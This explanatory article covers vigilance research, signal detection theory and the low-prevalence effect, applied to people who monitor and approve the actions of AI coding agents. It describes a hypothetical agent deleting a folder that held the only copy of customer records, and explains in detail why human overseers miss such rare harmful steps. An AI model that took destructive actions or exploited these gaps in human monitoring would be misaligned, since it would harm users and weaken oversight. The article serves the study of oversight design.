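# How often people catch rare errors when monitoring automated work

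## What does it mean to monitor work that is mostly correct?

Monitoring automated work means watching a machine or program do a job and stepping in when it goes wrong. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the laboratory study of this kind of monitoring to 1948, when N. H. Mackworth published his first experiments on how well people keep noticing brief, occasional signals. Factory inspectors, radiologists and programmers who review each other's code face the same problem, as do, more recently, people who supervise AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal by taking actions themselves instead of only answering questions. In all these jobs, the work is nearly always right, and the person's task is to catch the rare errors.

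Suppose a developer asks an agent to tidy up an old software project. Over an afternoon the agent takes 400 steps, such as opening files, running tests, renaming things, and deleting temporary folders. One step deletes a folder that looks temporary but holds the only copy of some customer records. The other 399 steps are fine. Each step scrolls past as a line or two of text, and the developer has to notice the bad one and stop it in time. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) similarly describes agents' work as streams of tiny actions with no obvious points at which to intervene. The actions may each be low-stakes but do severe damage together, and reviewing all of them would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

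This arrangement is usually called human-on-the-loop. The system acts without prior approval while a person watches and can intervene, so it carries on if the person does nothing. An agent that needs approval for each action instead stops, shows a permission prompt (a request to allow or refuse that action), and waits for the person to respond.

Approving actions differs less from monitoring them in practice than it seems to. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, so approvers also mostly see actions that turn out to need no objection. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) distinguishes synchronous oversight, in which people watch in real time, from asynchronous oversight, in which they go through logs or audits afterwards. In both cases, people have to find a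 few bad items among many good ones.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring plus intervening. To intervene, a person must understand enough to see that action is needed and have enough control to take it. Detection rates measure only whether people notice errors, so a developer who spots the deletion two seconds too late counts as having detected the error, even though the records are lost.

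### Accuracy and detection

To put numbers on the job, take a clumsier agent, one that gets 10 steps wrong in every 1,000. The share of items that contain an error is the prevalence, here 1%. Each step then ends in one of four ways, and a fairly alert developer might produce these counts:

| | Developer stops the step | Developer lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful step (10) | Hit: 6 | Miss: 4 |
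| Correct step (990) | False alarm: 20 | Correct pass: 970 |

The detection rate, or hit rate, is the share of real errors that the monitor reports, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that the monitor reports as errors, here 20 out of 990, or about 2%. The two rates have different denominators, which matters a lot when errors are rare. With a false-alarm rate of only 2%, 20 of the 26 steps this developer stopped were still fine, so most interruptions look like wasted effort to the developer.

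Accuracy combines all four outcomes into one number, so it can be high even when no errors are caught. This developer judged 976 of 1,000 steps correctly, an accuracy of 97.6%. If the developer had approved every step without checking, accuracy would have risen to 99%, because 990 of the steps were correct, but detection would have fallen to zero. With one harmful step in 400, approving everything would give an accuracy of 99.75%.

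### Signal detection theory

The detection rate is a better measure than accuracy, but it depends on both how well the monitor can tell bad steps from good ones and how ready the monitor is to object. Signal detection theory, which came out of research on the limits of the senses, measures the two separately. Donald Broadbent explained it to vigilance researchers in 1961.

The developer has to judge each step by how suspicious it looks. Most correct steps look harmless, but a few look alarming, such as a bulk deletion that the job required. Harmful steps tend to look more suspicious, but some look like routine housekeeping. In the simplest version of the theory, the suspicion levels of correct steps form a bell curve, and those of harmful steps form a second bell curve of the same width, centered at a higher level of suspicion. The two curves overlap, so a correct step and a harmful one can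 look equally suspicious.

Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At a d' of zero the curves coincide and the monitor is guessing. The criterion is the cut-off: the developer stops any step that looks more suspicious than this and lets the rest go. Harmful steps beyond the cut-off are hits, and correct steps beyond it are false alarms. Both rates are observable, so one can work backwards from them to the distance between the curves:

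d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half of the curve lies below the centre, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1. For the developer in the table, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.02) is −2.05, so d' = 0.25 − (−2.05) = 2.30.

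Only 2% of correct steps lie above the cut-off, so the cut-off is 2.05 standard deviations above the mean for correct steps. Because 60% of harmful steps lie above it, it is 0.25 standard deviations below the mean for harmful steps. The two means are therefore 2.05 + 0.25 = 2.30 standard deviations apart.

A d' of 2.30 is fairly good. With the cut-off midway between the curves, this developer would catch nearly nine of the ten harmful steps but would also raise about 124 false alarms. Few people would put up with that many for long. The best cut-off depends on how rare errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

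Detection can also get worse in different ways. The table below starts from the same developer and makes one change at a time. The fractions are averages over many such runs.

| What changes | Hits (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) | Computed d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 20 | 2.30 |
| Developer demands more evidence | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.30 |
| Developer gets worse at telling steps apart | 2.4 | 20 | 1.35 |
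| Developer looks away half the time | 3 | 10 | 1.80 |

A stricter criterion and a loss of sensitivity can each lower the detection rate from 60% to 24%, and only the false alarm rate can distinguish them. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) make this point in *Beyond detection rate*, criticizing much of the vigilance literature for having relied on detection rates alone. They add that people raise so few false alarms in classic vigilance tasks that a stricter criterion has no room to lower the number, which makes it look just like a loss of sensitivity.

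The developer in the last row of the table is as good as ever at detecting errors while looking, but the formula still gives a drop in sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate treat not attending as a separate explanation for missed signals, which is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. Signal detection theory describes a monitor's errors well, but it doesn't explain why the monitor made them.

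### Four reasons for a miss

People may miss rare errors partly because of how long they have been monitoring. Mackworth found that detection of rare signals falls as a monitoring task goes on, an effect called the vigilance decrement. The same person, facing the same kind of error at the same prevalence, is less likely to catch it later in the task than earlier. Researchers still disagree about how much of this decline reflects lower sensitivity, a change in response criterion, or inattention.

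When errors become rare, people miss a larger share of them. This low-prevalence effect can occur regardless of how long they have been watching. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment, published by Baddeley and Colquhoun in 1969, in which people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger than the rest. The experimenters varied the share of such rows from 2% to 36%. As the odd rows became more common, people reported a larger share of them and also raised more false alarms. Because hits and false alarms rose together, the result suggests a shift in people's criterion for reporting a row more than a change in their eyesight. Trust in a machine can't explain the result, because no machine was doing the work for them.

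A monitor's trust in whoever or whatever produced the work can affect how closely they check it. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its failures warrant, typically because it has been reliable. The related term automation bias means following an automated suggestion, or relying on the absence of a warning, instead of checking the evidence oneself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests (small automatic checks of individual functions). A developer might read the same code far more closely if it came from a new colleague.

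Outside the laboratory, these causes occur together, so people confuse them. A dependable agent makes few errors, so the person monitoring it sees long runs of good work between them, which are a sensible reason to trust the agent. In an Anthropic experiment, testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early. By then they had spent longer at the task and seen more harmless prompts. Fatigue, a lower expectation of trouble and growing trust would each produce that decline. To separate these causes, an experimenter has to vary one and hold the others constant. The experimenter could test people early and late at a fixed prevalence of errors, change the prevalence while keeping watches the same length, or keep the errors identical and change only what people believe about the system.

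A fourth possibility is that the monitor lacks the knowledge or evidence to recognise the error, in which case more alertness does not help. If the developer's screen shows only the name of the deleted folder, and the name gives no sign that it held customer records, the harmful step looks exactly like a correct one. For that error d' is zero, and moving the criterion only trades misses for false alarms. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that the monitor's place in the process matters, because someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a single command.

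*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that knowledge matters even when errors are common and tasks are short. In the study, 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, a fault that triggers no warning and passes the available checks. In two others the code visibly failed the checks. Although four of the six results were faulty and the silent-defect tasks took only minutes, people still missed most of the silent defects. Beginners found and fixed 16.7% of them, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

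There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Trust may also have played a part, since a passing check gives people a reason to stop looking. But people could get the information they needed by reading the code, rereading the requirements or running their own tests, though knowing which test to run takes some skill in Python.

### Comparing detection rates across fields

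Calculating a detection rate requires a count of all the real errors, including those nobody noticed. That count is rarely available in ordinary work, so researchers often plant errors themselves, and their choice of errors strongly affects the rate they measure. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of silent defects that people resolved ranged from 8% on one programming task to 75% on another, with the same interface and pool of participants. An average over such tasks depends as much on the selection of defects as on the people, so comparing it with a rate from radiology would not show that one profession is more careful.

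What monitors know about the test also matters. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants at the start that the automatic checks covered only basic functionality, and showed them the results of their first three tasks before they began the next three. Resolution of silent defects then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Either the feedback or practice may have caused the rise, but developers at work seldom get such feedback or are told what the checks miss. Anthropic's testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. People who know that errors are coming will probably search harder than they would during ordinary work, so announced tests may overstate how often monitors catch errors.

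In Anthropic's experiment, a research vendor replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the 1,053 testers refused it. Anthropic doesn't report the testers' false-alarm rate, the share of harmless commands they refused, so readers can't work out whether they had poor sensitivity or a very strict criterion for refusing, which call for different remedies. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, their sensitivity (d') was about 0.8, which is poor. If they refused 0.1%, it was about 2.0, and they missed the dangerous command mostly because their criterion was very strict.

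Laboratory studies can count false alarms properly, but their tasks are less realistic. In the task that Skinner and Giesbrecht recommend, viewers watch a stream of images and report the roughly one in ten that stay on screen for 1,120 milliseconds instead of 800. One in ten is rare by laboratory standards, but a dependable agent would make errors far less often. Swets and Kristofferson advised vigilance researchers in 1970 to use weaker signals and aim for false-alarm rates above 2%, so that they could estimate sensitivity reliably. A speaker at a 1976 symposium, whom Klein and Feltmate quote, objected that making people raise more false alarms might remove the long, uneventful wait that makes a vigilance task worth studying.

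## How much does detection fall as a watch goes on?

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked N. H. Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar observers were missing German submarines. On long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, the observers watched a screen for the small blips that marked a submarine. The review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that they had extensive training and every reason to pay attention, but missed more blips the longer they watched.

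Mackworth greatly simplified the job for the laboratory. As Shalev explains in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, people watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white face, one step a second, and had to report when it occasionally made a double jump by skipping a step. Shalev gives 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, or 1% of the steps. PsyToolkit, a website for running psychology experiments, gives just over half a percent, which is closer to the 12 per half-hour in Millisecond's *Macworth Clock Vigilance Test*, a computer version of the task. Either way, double jumps were about as rare as the errors of the clumsy agent described earlier, which got 1% of its steps wrong.

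Over a two-hour watch, detection accuracy dropped by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. Someone who caught eight of every ten double jumps at first would catch about seven later. Shalev calls the early drop drastic, which makes it sound larger than it was, but it was surprising that accuracy fell even that much so soon on such an easy task.

Mackworth also varied the conditions. A half-hour break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. Participants who had to wait for a telephone message while watching the clock for two hours did worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the message came and urged them to try harder. Mackworth told others to expect more signals after an hour, when an aircraft on a second display supposedly entered a danger zone, but this made no difference. Klein and Feltmate attribute the telephone call's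 benefit to the interruption rather than the encouragement. They may be right, but the call both interrupted and encouraged participants, so this result can't separate the two effects.

### How quickly the loss comes

The usual figures for how detection declines over time come from Warren Teichner, who pooled the early experiments. His 1974 analysis, quoted in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, found that the decline is complete 20 to 35 minutes into the watch and that at least half of it comes in the first 15. In an earlier version, *Predicting Human Performance III* (1972), he plotted detection rates against time on watch for 37 studies published between 1950 and 1971. The plot showed no clear pattern until he grouped the studies by how well people detected signals at the start. The grouped data showed detection falling by about 10 percentage points on average, with half of the loss in the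 first 15 minutes and nearly all of it by 35.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. Few of the studies had measured detection properly before the watch began, so Teichner used the highest rate each reported in the first 30 minutes as its starting level. The highest of several noisy measurements is usually too high, so later ones tend to look like a decline even if detection hasn't changed. On the other hand, a study that reported only one figure for the first half-hour had already averaged away much of the early drop. Teichner admitted that his estimates were probably well off, and he drew the curves by eye.

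The decline also varied widely around the average. In studies where people began by catching 90% to 99% of signals, detection seemed to level off at about 70%. Teichner saw no decline in studies where they began at 30% to 39%. He reached the 10-point figure by smoothing all the groups into one family of curves. Losses were largest when people had to follow a moving object. He left out one such task, watching a clock hand that sweeps continuously and occasionally pauses, because its losses were much larger than the others. He attributed the difference to tired eyes.

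The drop in detection also depends on how long each signal lasts. In a 1963 experiment with the sweeping hand, detection of pauses of 0.6 or 0.8 seconds mostly fell by an ordinary amount, while detection of shorter pauses fell sharply.

Detection falls much faster in some tasks than it did in Mackworth's. In the image-stream task that Skinner and Giesbrecht recommend, where people look for pictures that stay on screen slightly too long, it falls within three minutes. It is therefore not safe to assume that attention will hold for half an hour. The average curve also can't be used to predict when a particular person's attention will lapse. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, note that a steep drop followed by a plateau describes groups fairly well but seldom fits individuals, whose detection rises and falls in ways that averaging smooths out.

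### Do people see less or report less?

A monitor who has become stricter about what to report as an error can still tell errors from correct items, and could catch more errors by accepting more false alarms. A monitor who has lost sensitivity would have to accept even more false alarms to catch the same number. In 1963, two pairs of researchers tried to find out which of these changes happens during a watch, and they reached opposite conclusions.

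Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that people adopt a stricter criterion as a watch goes on, but detection hadn't fallen in their experiment, so there was no decrement to explain. In 1965 they ran another experiment, using a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds and was occasionally a little brighter. After every flash, people said whether it was a bright one and whether they were sure. The confidence ratings let Broadbent and Gregory estimate sensitivity (d') at several levels of strictness at once, and they found no sign that it fell.

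J. F. Mackworth (not the N. H. Mackworth of the clock experiments) and M. M. Taylor used the sweeping clock hand and found that d' fell, even in a forced-choice version of the task. In that version, people had to choose which of several intervals contained the signal, so reluctance to report a signal couldn't lower their score.

J. F. Mackworth later compared the sweeping hand with the original jumping pointer and found that sensitivity (d') declined only with the sweeping hand. If that holds generally, the most famous demonstration of the vigilance decrement mostly shows people becoming less willing to report a double jump, with little change in how well they can see one. In another of her experiments, which used flashes of light, d' fell when the ordinary flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly.

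In 1976, Raja Parasuraman and D. R. Davies presented a classification of vigilance tasks that combined memory load with event rate, which is the number of items per minute, good and bad together. In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the judgment is in view, as when a reviewer compares two versions of a file side by side. In a successive task, the monitor has to compare each item with a remembered standard. In the published studies they reviewed, sensitivity declined only when a task was successive and items arrived about every 2.5 seconds or faster, and even then it didn't always decline.

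Parasuraman tested this with sounds in an experiment published in 1979. People listened either for a tone hidden in a burst of noise (simultaneous) or for a tone slightly louder than usual (successive), at 15 or 30 sounds a minute. He kept the share of signals the same at both rates, so prevalence couldn't explain a difference between them. Over 45 minutes, hits and false alarms both declined in all four conditions, as one would expect if people were becoming stricter about what they counted as a signal. Sensitivity declined only when people listened for louder tones at the faster rate.

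Later data didn't support this simple rule. In 1995 Judi See and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, covering 138 experimental conditions. They measured the drop in sensitivity between the first and last periods of a watch, divided by the random variation in the scores. The average was 0.71, and the great majority of conditions showed some loss. They also separated sensory tasks, such as judging brightness, from cognitive ones, which use letters, digits or other symbols. The table gives the average loss for each kind of task, with the number of conditions in brackets.

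| Kind of task | Slow events | Fast events |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, sensory | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Simultaneous, cognitive | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| Successive, sensory | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| Successive, cognitive | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

The largest average loss was for simultaneous sensory tasks with slow events, although the earlier rule predicts a loss only for successive tasks with fast events. However, four of the eight averages rest on seven conditions or fewer. Event rate and memory load still mattered, but their effects depended on whether the material was sensory or symbolic. From the slowest event rates to the fastest, the predicted loss rose from near zero to about 1.0 for successive sensory tasks and to about 0.5 for simultaneous tasks with symbols. It fell slightly for simultaneous sensory tasks and for successive tasks with symbols.

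The effect of 0.71 measures the size of the drop relative to the noise in the measurements, not how many more signals people missed. John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, had reviewed about 30 studies from the 1970s and estimated that d' typically fell by about 20% in the studies that found a reliable drop.

### The trouble with measuring d'

All of these estimates depend on counting false alarms, and most vigilance experiments produce so few that researchers can mistake a stricter criterion for a loss of sensitivity. The error can be large, as a hypothetical example shows.

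Suppose a person sees 300 correct items in each half of a watch. In the first half, they catch 80% of errors and have a true false-alarm rate of 0.1%. They then become stricter by half a standard deviation, while their sensitivity stays exactly the same. Their detection rate falls to 63% and their false-alarm rate to less than 0.02%. But with only 300 correct items, the experimenter will most likely count zero false alarms in both halves. The formula for d' can't handle a rate of zero, so a common fix is to pretend there was half a false alarm, which gives 0.17% each time:

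First half: d' = z(0.80) − z(0.0017) = 0.84 + 2.93 = 3.77

Second half: d' = z(0.63) − z(0.0017) = 0.34 + 2.93 = 3.27

The computed d' has dropped by 0.5, the full size of the change in criterion, even though the person can tell errors from correct items as well as before. Switching to A', a popular alternative measure, doesn't solve the problem, because A' also falls in simulations reviewed by Klein and Feltmate when people become stricter but their true sensitivity stays constant.

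David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued in 2016 that this artefact accounts for much of the apparent loss of sensitivity in modern vigilance tasks. In their experiment, people watched a series of words and responded to any that named a four-legged animal. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects, which people were unlikely to mistake for targets. For the other group, some words were lures that named animals without four legs, and these were as common as the targets. When the researchers analysed all the responses, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity over time. When they compared only targets with lures, where people made enough false alarms to measure, the loss disappeared and only the shift to a stricter criterion remained.

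This is a good demonstration that the artefact can happen, but it's one experiment on word meanings. Fraulini and colleagues published a rebuttal, and Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the older literature. The artefact still weakens the meta-analysis by See and colleagues, because averaging 138 estimates doesn't remove an error that pushes many of them in the same direction.

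The formula also partly records inattention as lower sensitivity. Inattention could also explain J. F. Mackworth and Taylor's forced-choice result. Forced choice rules out reluctance to report, but someone who was daydreaming when the clock hand paused has to guess, which lowers their score just as worse eyesight would.

In 2021, Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani separated lapses of attention from changes in sensitivity and criterion by varying how strong the signals were. People who are paying attention should catch almost every obvious signal, so the share of obvious signals they miss measures how often their attention lapses. How steeply detection rises as signals get stronger reflects sensitivity, and the strength at which people start saying yes reflects their criterion. McCarley and Yamani found that over the watch, lapses increased, the criterion became stricter and sensitivity fell.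 Hemmerich and colleagues report that later studies using the same method found only the increase in lapses and the stricter criterion. One of these studies reanalyzed data from a large experiment and found that lapses better explained an apparent loss of sensitivity.

The stricter criterion is the best-established part of the decrement, followed closely by lapses. A real loss of sensitivity is plausible for fast tasks that rely on memory, but its size is unknown. Lapses are the most serious problem for anyone designing a monitoring job, because making errors more conspicuous on the screen won't help a person who isn't looking at it.

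### Why detection falls

The oldest explanation still in wide use is that watching is hard work and drains some limited mental resource faster than it can recover. This predicts that people will decline faster when the task is harder or when they start out tired, and experiments have found both. But nobody has identified the resource. Some studies have found that low blood sugar, an obvious candidate, has no effect on sustained attention. People also recover faster than we would expect if the resource had run out. N. H. Mackworth's participants improved as soon as the telephone message came, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite an experiment in which rewards briefly improved performance. Defenders can reply that the brain holds back a reserve for when the effort seems worthwhile, but then motivation explains much of the decline.

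Underload theories attribute the decline to boredom. They hold that the task uses too little of people's capacity, so they carry on mechanically or start thinking about something else. People do report more off-task thoughts as a watch goes on, and in some experiments they do better when the task becomes more varied or engaging. But harder tasks often make the decline worse, which supports depletion theories. If boredom were the whole problem, harder tasks should hold people's attention better.

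A possible compromise is that both too little and too much demand are harmful. A recent study found a decline under low and high mental load but none under moderate load, though this hasn't always replicated. The compromise is also hard to refute unless researchers say in advance what level of load counts as moderate.

Other theories attribute the decline to a change in priorities. In the opportunity-cost model, people continually compare the value of carrying on with that of doing something else, usually without noticing. As a watch continues without results, they shift to other goals more often. This explains why rewards help, but not why the benefit fades so fast. The model also doesn't easily explain the radar observers' decline, since few reasons to keep watching are much stronger than an enemy submarine. In the related resource-control theory, people's capacity stays constant but their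 control over it weakens, so their attention returns to its default state, mind-wandering. The evidence for this is limited so far. One study found no decline in executive control over time, and another found only a fairly small correlation between the decline in control and the decline in detection.

None of these theories is mainly about the shift in the criterion, which is the part of the decrement with the best evidence. The most direct explanation for that shift is that people learn how rare the signals are. Teichner noted that experimenters typically gave people a short practice session in which signals were far more frequent than in the real watch. Participants therefore began the watch expecting too many signals and became more reluctant to report them as the minutes passed without any. An analysis of 30 published studies supports this, finding that people start by reporting more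 signals than there are and then move towards the true number.

If this is right, some of what looks like fatigue in vigilance experiments is a delayed reaction to low prevalence. But that reaction can't explain all of the decline. A half-hour rest restored detection completely, and it shouldn't have made anyone forget how rare double jumps are. And when N. H. Mackworth told people to expect more signals, they should have become more willing to report them, but their performance didn't change, perhaps because they didn't believe him.

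### From the clock to real jobs

In the 1960s, critics began asking whether these findings applied outside the laboratory. E. Elliott pointed out in 1960 that close simulations of radar and sonar searches had never produced the classic early drop, and that most two-hour watches showed no fatigue effect. Research on the decline began with radar operators, but Teichner found only two acceptable data sets that used simulated radar, and neither showed a decline.

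Jack Adams and his coworkers ran the best-known experiments on this question, using displays with 6 to 36 sources that could each produce a signal at any moment. People's performance declined little or not at all over several hours. In one three-hour study, they rarely missed a signal and took only about a second longer to respond by the end. The researchers concluded that the decline would make no practical difference to most real systems. However, *Vigilance and Target Detection* notes that detection across the whole series was far from perfect.

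Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone (1977), in *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, simulated the job of supervising a highly automated air traffic control system and catching the faults that its computer missed. They had 48 male students watch a radar screen with 4, 8 or 16 aircraft on it for two hours. Each aircraft had a small block of text beside it, and the fault was an altitude reading that changed to 999. There were ten faults per half-hour, and each stayed on the screen for up to a minute.

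The students missed one fault out of 1,920. With 4 and 8 aircraft, they took about 2.5 and 3.7 seconds on average to respond, and didn't slow down over the two hours. With 16 aircraft, the average was 7.6 seconds and rose during the session. The quickest responses stayed about the same, but the slowest went from about 17 seconds in the first half-hour to 23 in the last, which Thackray and colleagues took as a sign of growing lapses in attention. An earlier study by Howell, Johnston and Goldstein found a bigger effect. On their most crowded display, when signals were infrequent, the average delay rose from 8 to 22 seconds over 100 minutes.

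These experiments suggest why results from clocks and radar screens differ. A double jump is over in a second, so anyone whose mind wanders at that moment misses it. The 999 stayed visible until the student's attention came back, so a lapse that would have caused a miss in N. H. Mackworth's experiment only delayed detection in this one. Whether that helps in a real job depends on how long the error stays visible and how soon it does damage. For a developer watching an agent delete files, noticing 20 seconds late may be no better than missing the deletion, whereas a faulty line of code will still be there the next day.

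Experience may also protect against this decline. Real operators have years of practice, while participants in vigilance experiments usually get a few minutes. Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until they could recognise certain targets almost automatically, and detection of those targets then held steady throughout the watch. Such training would help less where the errors keep changing, because people can't practise recognising faults they have never seen.

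Peter Hancock goes further than the older critics, arguing that the experiments produce the decrement by forcing people to sit through a watch they would never have chosen. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that many jobs impose that kind of watch. They cite studies of automated driving in which drivers got worse at detecting critical events over time, even in realistic conditions, and similar declines in surveillance and military monitoring. But they also cite a study of people reading mammograms, in which sensitivity to signs of cancer did not decline with time.

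## Why are rare errors missed more often than common ones?

Lapses of attention alone can't explain the low-prevalence effect. In Baddeley and Colquhoun's experiment with rows of disks, people could miss a target through a moment's inattention, but later researchers found the same effect in searches where each picture stayed in view until the person moved on.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Other researchers have since found the same effect with targets including letters, road hazards and cancers, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

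Fatigue explains little of this. In 2007 Fleck and Mitroff ran a similar experiment, reported in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Ten of their participants gave one final answer per display. They missed 10% of the tools when tools appeared in 50% of displays, 19% when they appeared in 10%, and 31% when they appeared in 2%. Half of the participants started with the rare tools and half finished with them, and the order made no systematic difference. The block with rare tools was five times as long as the others, so fatigue may have contributed to the misses, but participants could take a break after every 200 displays.

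The ability to sustain attention also seems mostly separate from the ability to find rare targets. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, gave 141 students a 15-minute vigilance task and a search for rare targets. Students whose performance held up better during the vigilance task did only slightly better on the search (a correlation of 0.29). But average performance barely changed during the vigilance task, so this is a weak test.

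### The best criterion when errors are rare

Part of the effect is what a sensible person would do. Suppose a monitor examines an item and thinks it has probability q of being an error. Reporting it brings the value of a hit if it is an error and the cost of a false alarm if it isn't. Letting it pass brings either the cost of a miss or the value of a correct pass. Reporting is the better choice when

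q × (value of a hit + cost of a miss) > (1 − q) × (value of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm)

The probability q depends on how common errors are and on what the item looks like. Bayes' rule combines the two. It starts with the odds before looking, p/(1 − p), where p is the prevalence, and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier an error is to look like this than a correct item is. The result is the odds that this item is an error, q/(1 − q). Putting that into the inequality gives the lowest likelihood ratio at which the monitor should report an item:

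best likelihood ratio = ((1 − p)/p) × ((value of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm)/(value of a hit + cost of a miss))

The first factor is 1 when half of the items are errors and 99 when 1% are. Suppose 1% of an AI agent's steps are harmful, and one step looks 50 times as typical of harmful steps as of harmless ones. The odds that it is harmful are still only 50 to 99, a probability of about one in three. If blocking a harmless step is as bad as allowing a harmful one, the developer should allow it.

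A monitor with a d' of 3, who is better at telling items apart than the developer described earlier, would catch 93% of errors at 50% prevalence but 49% at 1% prevalence. These rates assume that the two bell curves have equal width, that misses and false alarms are equally bad, and that the monitor uses the best cut-off. At 50% prevalence, that cut-off is the midpoint between the curves, 1.5 standard deviations below the mean for errors. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is d' times the distance from this midpoint. At 1% prevalence, correct items outnumber errors 99 to 1, so the cut-off moves up by ln(99)/3 = 1.53 standard deviations, to just above the mean for errors.

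| Prevalence | Cost of a miss | Best likelihood ratio | Detection rate | Errors caught in 10,000 items | False alarms in 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same as a false alarm | 1 | 93% | 4,666 of 5,000 | 334 |
| 1% | Same as a false alarm | 99 | 49% | 49 of 100 | 12 |
| 1% | 99 times a false alarm | 1 | 93% | 93 of 100 | about 660 |

The monitor in the second row misses half of the errors, even though it makes as few mistakes as possible, 63 in 10,000 items. If only one item in 400 contained an error, as in the tidying job with the deleted customer records, a monitor that kept its mistakes to a minimum would catch just 31% of the errors.

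In the last row, a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which exactly cancels the effect of prevalence. Detection returns to 93%, but only about one in eight reported errors is real. That many false alarms may be well worth accepting when the errors are cancers or deleted records. The developer in the first section, who caught 60% of harmful steps with a d' of 2.30, behaved like someone who thinks a miss is about 12 times as bad as a needless interruption.

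People seem to shift their criterion in the direction that is optimal under the formula. As tools became rarer in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.22% and then 0.06%. Together with the miss rates, these figures give a d' of about 3.7 at all three prevalences. The criterion shifted by about 0.8 standard deviations between the most common and the rarest tools, whereas the optimal shift is about 1.0 if the relative seriousness of misses and false alarms stays the same. The d' values agree this closely partly by luck, because the whole group made only four to seven false alarms at each prevalence.

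In the formula, a large penalty for misses can make up for low prevalence, but people don't treat the two as equivalent. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) found that larger rewards for rare targets helped people find them. When reward and prevalence conflicted, however, prevalence had the stronger effect.

### Stopping the search too soon

The formula assumes that the monitor has already examined the item. In a cluttered picture or a long file, people also have to decide when to stop looking, and low prevalence gives them a reason to stop early. Suppose someone has checked half of a picture thoroughly and found nothing. If half of all pictures contain a target, there is a one-in-three chance that the other half of this picture contains one. If only 1% of pictures contain a target, the chance is about one in 200.

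Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010 that prevalence changes both the criterion people use for calling something a target and the point at which they give up searching. Eye-tracking studies support both changes. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues report in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects per picture and take longer to reach the target. They are also less likely to recognise a target once they have looked straight at it, which quitting early can't explain.

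In Peltier and Becker's study, students who spent longer on displays without a target tended to find more of the rare targets (a correlation of 0.79). But making people slow down may not help, since misses stayed high when Wolfe and other colleagues penalised people for answering too fast. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that these people may have just waited before starting to search, which would explain why the extra time didn't help.

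### Pressing the usual key

Fleck and Mitroff thought that many misses happened because people who had seen hundreds of displays without a tool pressed the "no tool" key almost automatically, then realised a moment too late that they had seen one. To test this, they let another ten participants reverse their previous answer by pressing a key during the next display. As tools became rarer, these participants missed 8%, 19% and 27% of them before corrections, and 4%, 10% and 10% after.

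Participants who couldn't correct their answers also slowed down by about 160 milliseconds just after missing a rare tool. Nobody had told them about the mistake, so they presumably noticed some of their misses. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence doesn't affect the error rate when people can correct their answers.

That claim is too strong, because misses still rose from 4% to 10%, and with ten people and 20 rare tools each, the experiment could easily have failed to confirm a real difference of that size. Peltier and Becker add that two later studies, one of them their own, didn't reproduce the result, and that Mitroff himself later published evidence of the low-prevalence effect.

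An experiment by Kunar and colleagues also suggests that slips explain only some of the misses. Students looked for cancers in mammograms, 4% of which contained one, and could correct their previous answer. After each block, one group was told, whatever their real score, that they were missing about 40% of the cancers while most people missed 20%. This group then missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms than a group without feedback, with no reliable difference in sensitivity. A change in their criterion for reporting a cancer would explain this, but slips wouldn't, because students could already correct them.

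Habit may matter more in jobs where people give the same quick answer over and over. A developer who approves dozens of permission prompts in a row is in a similar position to Fleck and Mitroff's participants but, unlike them, may not be able to undo the last answer.

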